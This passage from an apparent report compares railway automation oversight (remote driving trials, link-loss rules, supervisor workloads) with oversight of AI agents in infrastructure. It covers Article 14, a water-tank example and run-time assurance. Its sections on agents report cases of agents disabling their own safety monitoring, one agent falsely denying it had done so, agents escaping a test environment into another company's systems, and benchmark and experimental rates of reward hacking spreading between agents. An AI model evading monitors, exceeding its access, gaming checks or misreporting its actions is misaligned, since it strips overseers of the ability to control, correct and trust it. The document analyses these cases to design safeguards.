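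The GoA2 sessions always came second and repeated the same scenarios, which participants said made them easier. That should have lowered their workload, so the increase is somewhat more convincing. But participants may have been more tired by then, and technical faults interrupted some of the sessions.

Some drivers wanted the display to show when ATO was going to brake. They expected to be blamed for its mistakes, but couldn't tell whether it had missed a braking point or was about to brake. At 125 km/h, the train travels 35 m every second that a driver waits to find out, but a driver who intervenes early will sometimes override a system that was working properly.

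### How remote driving works

In remote driving, a person at a desk does the work of the driver in the cab. Europe's Rail's *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* (2026) treats it both as a service in its own right and as a fallback for unattended trains. As a service, it could save drivers a trip to a distant yard just to move a train a few kilometres. The equipment can be quite simple. *ARTE*, by Bekehermes, Arslan and Naumann, describes a German trial in which the remote control was a tablet computer.

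Much of the newest evidence comes from R2DATO, a Europe's Rail project on automated and remotely driven trains. In summer 2025, the Dutch operator NS drove a regional train between Hengelo and Enschede from a desk in Utrecht, about 120 km away. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 92 runs covering about 750 km at up to 125 km/h. Most runs moved the train between stations and the yards where it parks. A safety driver rode in the cab throughout.

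Cameras at the front of the train film the track. An onboard computer compresses the video and sends it over the public 4G or 5G network to the remote driver's desk, where screens show it beside the speed and other readings. The driver moves a lever much like the one in the cab, and the command travels back over an encrypted link to the train's control computer, which applies power or brakes. The train's protection system can still stop the train, whatever command arrives from the desk.

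In the Dutch trial, the picture usually reached the screen 150 to 200 milliseconds after the camera captured it, with occasional peaks of 1.2 seconds. Typical delays were longer in a 2024 Swiss trial, in which 24 drivers in Zurich took turns controlling a locomotive in a yard several kilometres away. *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (Rappo, Wyss and Napoli, 2026) reports an average delay of about 500 milliseconds and a maximum of about 750.

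The table shows how far a train travels during each delay:

| Delay | Distance at 30 km/h | Distance at 125 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s, upper end of the usual Dutch range | 1.7 m | 6.9 m |
| 0.5 s, Swiss average | 4.2 m | 17 m |
| 1.2 s, Dutch peak | 10 m | 42 m |
| 2 s, link lost before the Dutch train brakes | 17 m | 69 m |

The first three rows count only the delay in the picture, and the driver's command also takes time to travel back. A steady delay of 0.2 seconds still adds little to a fast train's stopping distance. The Dutch train can slow by about 1.1 m/s every second, so it needs roughly 550 m to stop from 125 km/h once the brakes are working, and the delay adds about 7 m. An extra 7 m matters much more when the driver is trying to stop 5 m from a buffer.

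Drivers may find changes in the delay harder to handle than the delay itself. Rappo and colleagues concluded that drivers could shunt at up to 30 km/h with a half-second delay, provided that it did not fluctuate much. Drivers can learn to allow for a constant delay by braking slightly early, but this doesn't prepare them for a delay that suddenly doubles.

### What remote drivers found difficult

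Braakman, van Schadewijk and Lammers (2026), in *Training guidelines, operational guidelines and instructions, training material*, describe a course for Dutch drivers with a written briefing, half an hour of instruction and three practice runs. The trainees were qualified drivers with at least a year's experience. They quickly learned to accelerate and brake, but most struggled to judge how far they were from a buffer or a point on the platform, and how early to brake from high speed.

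Part of the braking problem came from the desk, where the lightest brake setting braked the train harder than the same setting in the cab. The desk also gave no sensation of acceleration and no sound from the track. Several trainees went over the speed limit without noticing, and drivers in the trial reached 132 km/h where the limit was 125. Staff on the train helped by telling them how far from the target they had stopped, which would not be possible on an empty train.

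At Enschede Kennispark station, remote drivers missed the stopping target by more than 20 m in some runs. Their average error of 0.3 m makes the stops look more accurate than they were, because stops short of the sign counted as positive and stops beyond it as negative, and the two cancelled out.

Remote drivers made their most serious mistakes with signals. One had completed several runs and had just received a compliment on his performance. He then failed to register a yellow signal, a colour that was unusual on that route, and mistook the next signal, which was red, for yellow. The safety driver braked and stopped the train before the red signal. In another run, a safety driver intervened because the remote driver had not recognised a flashing yellow signal, which means the track ahead may be occupied.

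The Dutch report's summary lists only one safety-related intervention, but the detailed account describes both. With two in 92 runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 13 runs to one in 380, so the trial found a real problem but did not measure its frequency precisely. Better cameras may help, since the ones on the train made red and yellow hard to tell apart. When researchers asked the safety driver and the remote driver to call out each signal as soon as they were sure of it, the safety driver called them earlier.

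The Swiss drivers handled most tasks well, succeeding in 91% to 97% of attempts at several common manoeuvres, including stopping at a buffer and approaching another vehicle. But they spotted a drag shoe, a small metal wedge placed on the rail to stop wagons, in only about a quarter of attempts. One driver saw it only when the locomotive was about 9 m away, a distance it would cover in just over a second at 30 km/h.

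Braakman and colleagues also noticed fatigue among remote drivers at the end of training days with about four hours of tasks, including breaks. In the Dutch questionnaire on motion sickness, two of seven drivers reported no discomfort, three reported some, and two had minor complaints across eight to ten symptoms. All of these drivers were new to remote driving, and it is unclear how much their fatigue and discomfort would ease after months of practice.

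### When the link fails

A remotely controlled train needs a rule for what to do when it loses contact with its driver. In the Dutch system, the desk sent the train a regular signal. If none arrived for 2 seconds, the train cancelled the remote driver's commands and applied the full service brake until it stopped. At 125 km/h it could travel 69 m before braking began. A shorter limit would reduce that distance but would also stop the train for brief, harmless interruptions.

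After 1 second without a connection, the Swiss locomotive cut the power to its motors and sounded an alarm. If the connection did not return within 3 seconds, it applied the brakes.

The two systems also differed in how they gave control back. When the Swiss connection returned in time, the locomotive immediately applied whatever power setting the desk was sending. On the Dutch train, the lever at the desk had to be at zero before the driver regained control, so that the train would not suddenly accelerate. The Dutch rule seems safer, because the driver may have moved the lever while unable to see the track.

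Stopping a train that has lost its link may not be safe everywhere. The Dutch line has three level crossings between Hengelo and Enschede Kennispark, and a train could stop on one of them. Stopping an unattended train in a tunnel would also conflict with the practice of taking passengers to a station after an alarm. A railway could let a train with a working automatic system continue to a suitable place, but a train that needs a remote driver can usually no longer drive itself.

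Link failures can also affect many trains at once. During one weekend of the Dutch trial, a festival with 17,500 visitors near Enschede station overloaded the mobile network and made remote driving impossible. Large events are also when a railway runs extra trains and a stuck train is most disruptive. Braakman and colleagues recommend reserving network capacity for trains. This would deal with crowded networks, but not with a failed mast or a power cut.

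### Supervising a train and driving it

A remote supervisor oversees trains that drive themselves, and needs to know enough to decide whether to stop one or let it continue. A remote driver also needs to know where the train is, which way it is facing, which signal applies to it and what is on the track. *Control centre development for Automatic Train Operations* similarly distinguishes monitoring a whole fleet from taking direct control of single trains. In that paper, the same control centre is expected to diagnose faults from a distance, fix them where possible, and move a train by remote control if necessary.

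NS tested the switch from supervising to remote driving with a train running at GoA4. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports 49 automatic runs covering about 392 km, again with a safety driver on board. A person in Utrecht could brake the train, wait for it to stop, switch to remote driving and carry on. The same procedure worked after the train had stopped itself because it no longer met the conditions for automatic running.

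Because the train is standing still, the remote driver does not have to understand the situation in a few seconds, but may still not know where the train is. In one Swiss test, drivers took over a locomotive just before two tracks joined, with the signal that applied to it out of sight behind them. They worked out its position correctly in only two-thirds of attempts. The hostler in Kuala Lumpur who drove his failed train the wrong way through a tunnel made a similar mistake while on board.

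The Dutch remote-driving trial made this part of the job easier than it would be in service. Each driver stayed with the same train, knew where it had come from and hardly used the map on the desk. A fallback driver would connect to an unfamiliar train after something had gone wrong. Bainbridge described industrial operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A remote driver with passengers waiting in a tunnel is unlikely to have that long.

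Handover also needs a rule for when two people want control. NS gave priority to the driver on the train, who could override the remote desk at any time with the brake lever or take over by inserting a key. The remote driver could get control only if the system had verified their identity, nobody in the cab had control and the link was working properly. This made sense for a prototype, because the person on board could see more and act faster. Giving the cab priority would not help on an empty train. British regulators would limit the speed of remote recovery and require a clear view ahead.

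The automatic train's cameras also had a limited range. In daylight, they reliably detected a person at up to about 50 m and another train at up to about 70 m. Braakman and colleagues calculate that the automatic train could stop within 50 m from 34 km/h, allowing 1 second before the brakes respond. From 80 km/h it would need 247 m. If it first detected a person 50 m ahead at that speed, it would still be travelling at about 75 km/h when it reached them. A remote supervisor watching the same cameras could do little to help, because they would see the picture even later.

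Once the engineers had fixed early problems, the detection system missed no obstacles in the moving tests. But those tests took place at about 20 km/h in good weather, mostly with buffers and parked trains as obstacles. The system also sometimes slowed the train for people standing safely behind the platform line. On a busy route, a remote supervisor might spend much of the day dealing with such false alarms.

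Passengers seem uneasy about relying on someone they can't see. In the Europe's Rail survey of 519 people, only 7% chose GoA4 as the most acceptable grade, compared with 47% for GoA3 and 36% for GoA2. However, 53% said they did not mind whether a human or an autonomous system operated the train. They may care less about who drives than about having someone on board if they fall ill or another passenger threatens them. The respondents came from social media and a paid panel, and nearly half lived in southern Europe, so the percentages may not hold for European passengers as a whole.

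### Rio Tinto's ore trains

The mining company Rio Tinto has supervised driverless trains from a distance for much longer than these trials lasted. Its trains carry iron ore from mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia to ports. The first driverless delivery, in July 2018, carried about 28,000 tonnes of ore about 280 km while staff in Perth monitored it from more than 1,500 km away. The locomotives have cameras, but the trains normally drive themselves, so the staff in Perth are supervisors in the sense used above.

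These trains suit remote supervision better than most. They carry no passengers, run through thinly populated country and belong to the company that owns the track. If one stops, the main consequence is delayed ore, although a repair crew may have to travel a long way to reach the train.

A loaded ore train derailed on the railway in February 2024, and in May a driverless train hit stationary wagons near Karratha and derailed. Nobody was hurt. A remote supervisor watching a camera would have had little chance of preventing the collision. A loaded train that slows by 0.25 m/s every second needs about 1 km to stop from 80 km/h, and even a driver in the cab might not have seen the wagons in time. Preventing this kind of collision depends on the signalling system detecting the wagons, and on staff keeping other trains away if it does not.

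The absence of injuries is weak evidence about passenger railways, because nobody was on the train. Rio Tinto's experience shows that a company can run heavy trains over long distances for years without a driver on each one. It is much weaker evidence of how quickly a supervisor in Perth could take over a train carrying a thousand frightened passengers.

### How many trains one person can look after

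One person can supervise several trains that are running normally, but can drive only one at a time. The number of trains each person can handle therefore depends on how often the trains need help and how long that help takes each time.

Suppose each running train needs a remote driver once every 10 hours on average, and each job takes an average of 12 minutes, about as long as a run in the Dutch remote-driving trial. The table is based on the assumptions that calls come at random, jobs vary widely in length, and a stopped train makes no further calls.

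| Trains per remote driver | Share of time the driver is busy | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 39% | 7 minutes |
| 40 | 75% | 28 minutes |

Going from 20 trains to 40 doubles the workload but makes the average wait about four times as long. A railway that looked only at how busy its staff were could therefore overestimate its margin at 40 trains. Two drivers who share 40 trains would do better than two with 20 each, because either could take the next call.

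The calculation is too optimistic if trains fail together. If a network fault stopped 20 trains at once and each needed 12 minutes of remote driving, the last would wait nearly four hours. Railways would need extra remote drivers for such days, or staff who could reach the trains. The extra drivers would have little to do on ordinary days, so keeping them in practice would again be a problem.

It would also be risky to let one person both supervise the fleet and drive the trains that fail. They could not watch the other trains properly while driving, and the Dutch and Swiss trials suggest that remote driving takes most of a person's attention. If a second person takes over the monitoring, the first must brief them on each train before starting to drive.

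Neither the Dutch nor the Swiss remote-driving trial tested these numbers, because each remote driver had only one train. The Dutch trial used six people for one train: a safety driver, a supervisor and a test leader on board, and a research leader and a human factors researcher working alongside the remote driver. The researchers also left out emergencies and most equipment failures, which are the main reasons an unattended train would need a remote driver.

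A more useful trial would give one person a realistic number of trains, interrupt long quiet periods with unexpected faults, and measure how long the person took to understand each problem as well as to move the train. It would also need enough shifts to show how performance changes as the novelty wears off. Researchers could run most of it in a simulator, where no safety driver is needed to stop the train if a remote driver misreads a red signal.

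## AI agents in critical infrastructure: present rules and observed behaviour

General AI agents have no operating history comparable to the railways'. Power, water and transport companies have used them for only the past few years, mostly for office work. Europe's main rules on overseeing these agents have not yet taken effect. Most of what researchers know about how agents respond to limits comes from software jobs and laboratory tests, where mistakes can't disrupt essential services.

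### Advice and direct control

Engineers call the computers that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers operational technology, to distinguish them from office systems. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance on using AI in these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) sorts the uses by layer, from the equipment that touches the physical process up to the company's business network:

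| Layer | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train models and spot deviations |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Models that warn operators of early signs of a fault |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs and making recommendations to operators |
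| 4 and 5 | Business networks | AI agents and language models that improve work processes; threat detection |

Most AI near the machinery is narrow, such as a model trained to predict when a bearing will fail. Large language models, which power most general agents, typically work in the business layers, sometimes on data exported from the control network. The table mixes established uses with potential ones and doesn't count either, so it indicates only where the agencies expect to find agents.

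Two publicly announced projects in California fit this pattern. PG&E, which runs the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, began introducing a generative AI tool there in late 2024 to help staff search technical documents. In 2025 the state's grid operator announced a pilot of a tool that would analyse outage reports for its engineers. Both tools give people information, and neither project involved giving AI control of the plant or the grid.

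Athar and colleagues describe a range for railways that runs from advice, through supervised tasks, to control actions within set limits. ATO is at the control end of that range, but it is a specialised system rather than a general agent.

Advice can still have physical effects. Before the Fort Totten collision, staff had opened a work order for the faulty track circuit, but nobody acted on it in time. An agent that ranked maintenance jobs could move such an order down the list without controlling the signalling. CISA also lists autonomous defence against cyberattacks as a function of the business layers. A defensive agent could disconnect a suspicious device and halt a physical process it was not assigned to control.

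The agencies advise against letting language models make safety decisions in operational technology. CISA explains that developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same response. ATP's braking calculation has no such randomness, which makes it much easier to test.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" AI systems. In critical infrastructure, these are systems meant as safety components in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires their developers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice when it behaves abnormally and avoid relying on it too much.

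Article 14 also gives these people some of the powers that railways divide among drivers, controllers and protection systems:

| Power | What Article 14 requires | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| To stop | A person can interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state | Who holds the button, when to use it and what happens to the plant |
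| To release | Nothing specific | Who may restart the system and what they must check first |
| To change mode | A person can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Who runs the plant instead, and how they stay in practice |
| To bypass | Nothing specific | Who may disable a protection function, and whether the AI system can reach it |

The stop provision covers the AI system, not the plant it controls. If an agent halts halfway through a sequence of valve operations, the valves may stay where they are, much as the motor controller in Yokohama kept its last direction. A power grid is even harder to stop, because generation has to match demand every second.

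Beyond Article 14, the Act requires companies that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The controller at Shady Grove had the authority to stop the train, but feared he would lose his job if he overruled the system. An inspector who only checked that a job description included the word "authority" could easily miss such a problem.

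It is also uncertain which agents Article 14 covers. The Act's 2024 text defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure does not need to function, such as systems for monitoring water pressure. On a railway, ATP would fit this narrower description much better than ATO. An agent that runs pumps might therefore count as a safety component under the definition, because its failure could endanger people, but not under the preamble, because it operates the plant instead of protecting it.

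A utility that gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk job can also become the system's legal provider, even if another company built the model. The utility then has to design the oversight as well as staff it. That is difficult for a small water company, which may know its pumps well but have little idea how the model works.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly beforehand. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* gives the new date for critical infrastructure as 2 December 2027. The 2024 Act also exempts most high-risk systems already in service when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Developers often replace an agent's underlying model, so whether an agent stays exempt may depend on whether a new model counts as a significant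 change.

Trains mostly fall outside Article 14, because the Act leaves rail equipment to rail law. The 2026 amendment takes a similar approach to machinery. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the changes, the European Commission must write the Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules. A factory robot could therefore face much the same oversight requirement as a water company's AI, but under a different law and perhaps from a different date.

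### Voluntary guidance and grid rules

The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, its final section covers failsafe mechanisms, anomaly detection, and human-in-the-loop decisions, in which a person takes part before the AI system's output has an effect. A company that follows this advice may still have to decide which actions need approval, who may restart an agent after a fault, and whether the agent can change a protection system's settings.

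The guidance is more specific about what can go wrong. CISA warns that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause unnecessary shutdowns. It also warns that operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skill to run equipment manually. Railway researchers found or expected the same problems when they studied drivers and controllers. WaterISAC, the water sector's own body, passed the guidance to water companies the day after its release, in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025).

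North America's electricity grid has binding rules, but they predate AI agents and concern people. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) requires staff in real-time operating positions to hold NERC certificates. A regional coordinator can instruct a grid company to act, and the company must comply unless doing so is physically impossible, unsafe or unlawful. Staff who receive such an instruction by voice normally have to repeat it back.

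These rules specify who may give an order and who may refuse it, which Article 14 does not. But they don't specify how much of a certified operator's decision may come from an agent, so an operator who approves every suggestion without reading it can still have a valid certificate.

All of these rules also leave open how much risk is acceptable. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) describes deciding this as arguably the hardest step in making general-purpose AI safe, because it mixes technical and moral judgement. The paper notes that engineers in older fields may be able to look up an accepted threshold in a standard. ETCS equipment has such a threshold, but an operator installing an AI agent has none to apply, and would currently struggle to show that the agent met one.

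### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

OpenAI uses agents for its own software work and monitors them for misbehaviour. In October 2026 it disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened that monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

On 3 October, an agent repairing software disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. Earlier, while searching the company's chat history, it had been told not to send messages, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts as well. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new system. It removed the program's connection to the monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

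The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-6.1 Sol in the first case and GPT-6 Astra in the second. It adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

In railway terms, both agents used a bypass power that nobody had knowingly given them. Each considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then read a routine instruction as permission to weaken it. An audible warning might have stopped the Jubilee line operator, who had turned the wrong switch by mistake. It would probably have had less effect on the agents, because they already knew their choice affected the monitoring.

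The person who asked for no messages was presumably thinking about colleagues' inboxes. People often give instructions like this and rely on the listener to understand how far they extend. Repeating the instruction back, as grid staff do, would not have exposed the misunderstanding, because the agent had the correct wording but misunderstood what it covered.

OpenAI has suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents pushed too hard to finish their tasks. But it said publicly that it had no "satisfying explanation", and it is developing tests for whether its models tend to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions and firmer limits on what the agents can edit should help a good deal if they were only overeager. But if they were evading the monitor, good behaviour in a supervised trial would be weak evidence of their behaviour elsewhere.

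The false denial is a separate problem, because people often find out what an agent did by asking it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Under the British principles for unattended trains, the person who releases a train after an obstacle alarm must record the suspected cause. If that person had only an agent's own account to rely on, the record could be wrong when the agent itself was at fault.

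These disclosures can't show how often such behaviour occurs. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out the voluntary scheme behind them in September 2026, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Nobody outside the company knows how many jobs its agents completed in that time. Two cases in ten thousand jobs would be alarming for an agent near a control system, but two in a billion would be much less so. The scheme also relies on OpenAI to notice the behaviour and investigate itself, whereas independent bodies investigate serious railway accidents.

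Noticing a problem isn't always enough either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI's staff could presumably have halted the agents, but as with the work order at Fort Totten, nobody acted on the warning soon enough.

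### How often agents cheat in tests

Unlike the disclosures, test results include the total number of runs, so they can show how often agents misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures "reward hacking", in which an agent takes a shortcut to apparent success instead of doing the job properly. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker covered twenty models by early December 2026.

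The scenarios involve ordinary tasks and are not infrastructure tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several software teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This freed the space, so the agent would have passed a check of the disk alone.

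The table gives the published cheating rates for seven models. Two of the figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column gives the calculated probability that each model would cheat at least once in 20 similar tasks, assuming every task carried the same independent risk.

| Model | Runs with cheating | At least one cheat in 20 tasks |
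|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 57% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 81% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | 98% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | Over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99% |

The spread means that two agents that look equally capable may behave very differently when a shortcut is available. An operator therefore can't approve "AI agents" in general, or assume that a supplier's next model will behave like the last one. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

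The lowest scores are less precise than they look. According to Faisal, there are 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. If each scenario had only one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Scores of 1.1% and 4.1% aren't multiples of 0.8%, so some scenarios probably have several variants. The 0.8% score may still represent only a handful of runs, and a few more or fewer could change the ranking of the best models.

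An average over scenarios also does not show where the cheating occurs. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first would be much easier to manage, because an operator could avoid giving it that kind of task. The calculation in the table's last column suits only the second.

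Whether these figures predict anything about a power station is disputed. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, suggests that they do. An Anthropic study from August 2026, summarised by InternetUA, offers some support for this view. It found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

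On the other hand, an agent might take more care when the danger is obvious, and a well-run plant would give it fewer opportunities to cheat than a shared disk does. The tests can't settle this, but even the best-scoring model cheated, so it is hard to assume that an agent will respect a limit just because someone has stated it.

### When agents learn from one another

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, with some checking the work of others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads in such teams. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

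When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. After seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had caught and rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

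The shared record seems to have been a common cause of failure, like the broken wire in Yokohama, so an operator can't multiply the agents' separate error rates to estimate how often they will all fail together. Vaid gave the agents tasks with an automated check to pass, which much infrastructure work doesn't have. But an agent told to clear an alarm has a similar check, because the alarm can stop even if nobody has fixed the pump.

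## Applying the railway allocation to an AI agent: a worked example

Suppose a water company lets an AI agent run the pumps and valves that fill four storage tanks above a town. The agent reads weather forecasts, electricity prices and event listings, estimates how much water people will use, and decides when to pump. A tank overflows if the agent pumps too much, the taps lose pressure if it pumps too little, and a pipe can burst if it closes a valve too quickly.

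This company is imaginary, but Wen, Tang and colleagues (2026) simulated something similar in *WaterAdmin*. A language model read descriptions of local events and forecast demand on a five-level scale. A separate program, trained on the simulator, used the forecasts to set pump speeds and valve positions. The researchers did not let the language model control the equipment directly because it can choose impossible or unsafe settings and can take too long to answer.

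With the best version, which forecast six hours ahead, pressure exceeded the upper limit of 100 psi (6.9 bar) in 7.6% of cases and fell below the lower limit of 20 psi (1.4 bar) in 15.0%. Under the simulator's built-in rules, pressure was too high far more often (93.5%) but too low less often (3.1%). Training penalised the program for breaking the limits but didn't block it from breaking them, so a real company would need something else to enforce them.

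### Who has time to act

The time available determines who can usefully hold the power to stop. Suppose a tank has room for another 400 m³ when its high-level alarm sounds, and it is filling at 40 m³ a minute after subtracting what the town uses. It will overflow in 400 ÷ 40 = 10 minutes. If a controller takes 3 minutes to notice the alarm, check the readings and stop the pumps, the tank will gain another 120 m³, leaving room for 280 m³. A technician who lives 20 minutes away would arrive 10 minutes after the tank began to overflow.

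A pressure surge happens much faster. When a valve closes quickly, the water behind it stops and a pressure wave runs back along the pipe. The rise in pressure is roughly

pressure rise = density of water × speed of the wave × change in water speed

If the water was moving at 1 metre per second and the wave travels at 1,000 metres per second, the rise is 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1 million pascals. That is 10 bar, or about 145 psi, on top of the normal pressure. In a pipe 1 km long, the wave reaches the far end and returns in 2 seconds, and a valve that closes within that time produces the full surge. If the surge damages the pipe in those 2 seconds, no controller could have prevented it.

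Only a local device, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure, can act that quickly. Gearing the main valve so that it always closes slowly, whether the command comes from the agent or a person, would be even better.

Even 10 minutes may not be enough if several tanks need attention. Suppose all four alarms sound together because the agent has misjudged demand across the town. One controller deals with them in turn, taking 3 minutes for each:

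| Tank | Pumps stop after | Room left |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 minutes | 280 m³ |
| Second | 6 minutes | 160 m³ |
| Third | 9 minutes | 40 m³ |
| Fourth | 12 minutes | None, and 80 m³ has spilled |

The controller could do better by stopping all the pumps before investigating any of them. If each stop takes 30 seconds, all four tanks are safe within 2 minutes. But the controller would have to be willing to halt the whole system without knowing what is wrong. A float switch that closes each tank's inlet would work no matter how many alarms sounded.

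### Dividing the four powers

The company could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Agent | On-site staff | Control room | Protection layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To stop | Can stop any pump it is running | Can stop the equipment in front of them | Can stop any pump, or the agent itself | Stops filling at a set level |
| To release | Can restart a pump after its own routine stops | Inspect the site if readings don't reveal the cause | Decides after an alarm or automatic shutdown | Blocks a restart until readings are within limits |
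| To change mode | Can hand over control but not take it back | Can take local control | Can take over, and decides when the agent resumes | Switches to a simple backup controller |
| To bypass | None | Turn a key at the device | Must agree first | Caps the pumping rate during a bypass |

In this example, everyone can stop a pump because a mistaken stop on a railway usually causes only a delay. The same is true of a pump whose tank holds hours of water, although a long stop could be more serious.

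The conditions for restarting the pump depend on why it stopped. A train can restart by itself after a red signal, and the agent can restart a pump that it stopped to save electricity. After an automatic shutdown, someone in the control room should make the kind of record that British regulators require after an obstacle alarm before the pump restarts. The agent can supply readings for this record but shouldn't be its only source, since agents have given false accounts of their own actions.

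Approval can also go out of date. Suppose a controller lets the agent add 300 m³ to a tank with room for 400 m³, but another supply adds 150 m³ before the agent starts. If the agent then acts on the approval, it will spill 50 m³. *The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, an anonymous online essay, compares this problem to railway interlocking, which checks the state of the route when the signal is about to clear, even if someone has only just authorised the movement. The water company's equipment should check the tank's level when the agent gives the command.

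The European requirements for ATO suggest that when the mode changes, whoever takes over should acknowledge the change. If nobody does, the backup controller should run the pumps, because the town still needs water. The agent can't take control back by itself, since it might start a pump that a technician is repairing.

The agent has no power to bypass the protection layer. Where safety requires it, the Office of Rail and Road wants access to the hardware and software behind unattended trains, including remote access, limited to authorised people. It also expects railways to detect attempted unauthorised access and to test that detection routinely. The water company can make the bypass a physical key, used with the control room's agreement, and cap net filling at 10 m³ a minute while the key is turned. The last 400 m³ then takes at least 40 minutes to fill, which gives a person at the tank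 time to act. The cap serves the same purpose as the speed limit on a train running without its protection.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance is the general name for a design in which a simple, verified backup controller takes over from a complex one before it can cause harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a primary controller, which can be a person or an AI system, that does the normal work while a monitor watches the state of the machine. If the machine is about to leave the region where the backup can still keep it safe, the backup takes over. Engineers call the version with a simple switch between the two controllers the Simplex architecture.

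The difficult part is choosing when to switch to the backup. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet (0.6 m) from a wall and travelling at 100 mph (161 km/h). It hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to allow for the time the backup needs.

In the water example, the inlet valve must close slowly to avoid a surge. Suppose the protection layer takes 15 seconds to react and the valve takes another 90 seconds to close, during which the net inflow falls steadily to zero. The room needed is

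room = flow × delay + ½ × flow × closing time

which gives 40 × 0.25 + ½ × 40 × 1.5 = 40 m³. This is the same calculation as a train's stopping distance, with flow in place of speed. The layer must start to close the valve when the tank still has room for 40 m³. That happens 9 minutes after the alarm, so a controller has time to deal with three tanks, and the layer saves the fourth.

ATP is a form of run-time assurance whose backup does little more than brake. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* (2026) says the American version continuously calculates braking curves for each train, taking account of its speed and control settings. In both ATP and run-time assurance, the check doesn't depend on how the driver or primary controller makes decisions, so engineers don't have to verify it again whenever the primary controller changes, as Hobbs and colleagues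 point out. This would be very useful for an agent whose supplier keeps replacing the model, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller.

The backup for a water system must do more than ATP, because it has to keep the town supplied. It could start a pump when a tank is low and stop it when the tank is nearly full, without using forecasts or electricity prices. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not match everything the advanced controller can do. Pumping at the wrong time of day would cost more, but that is acceptable for a few hours.

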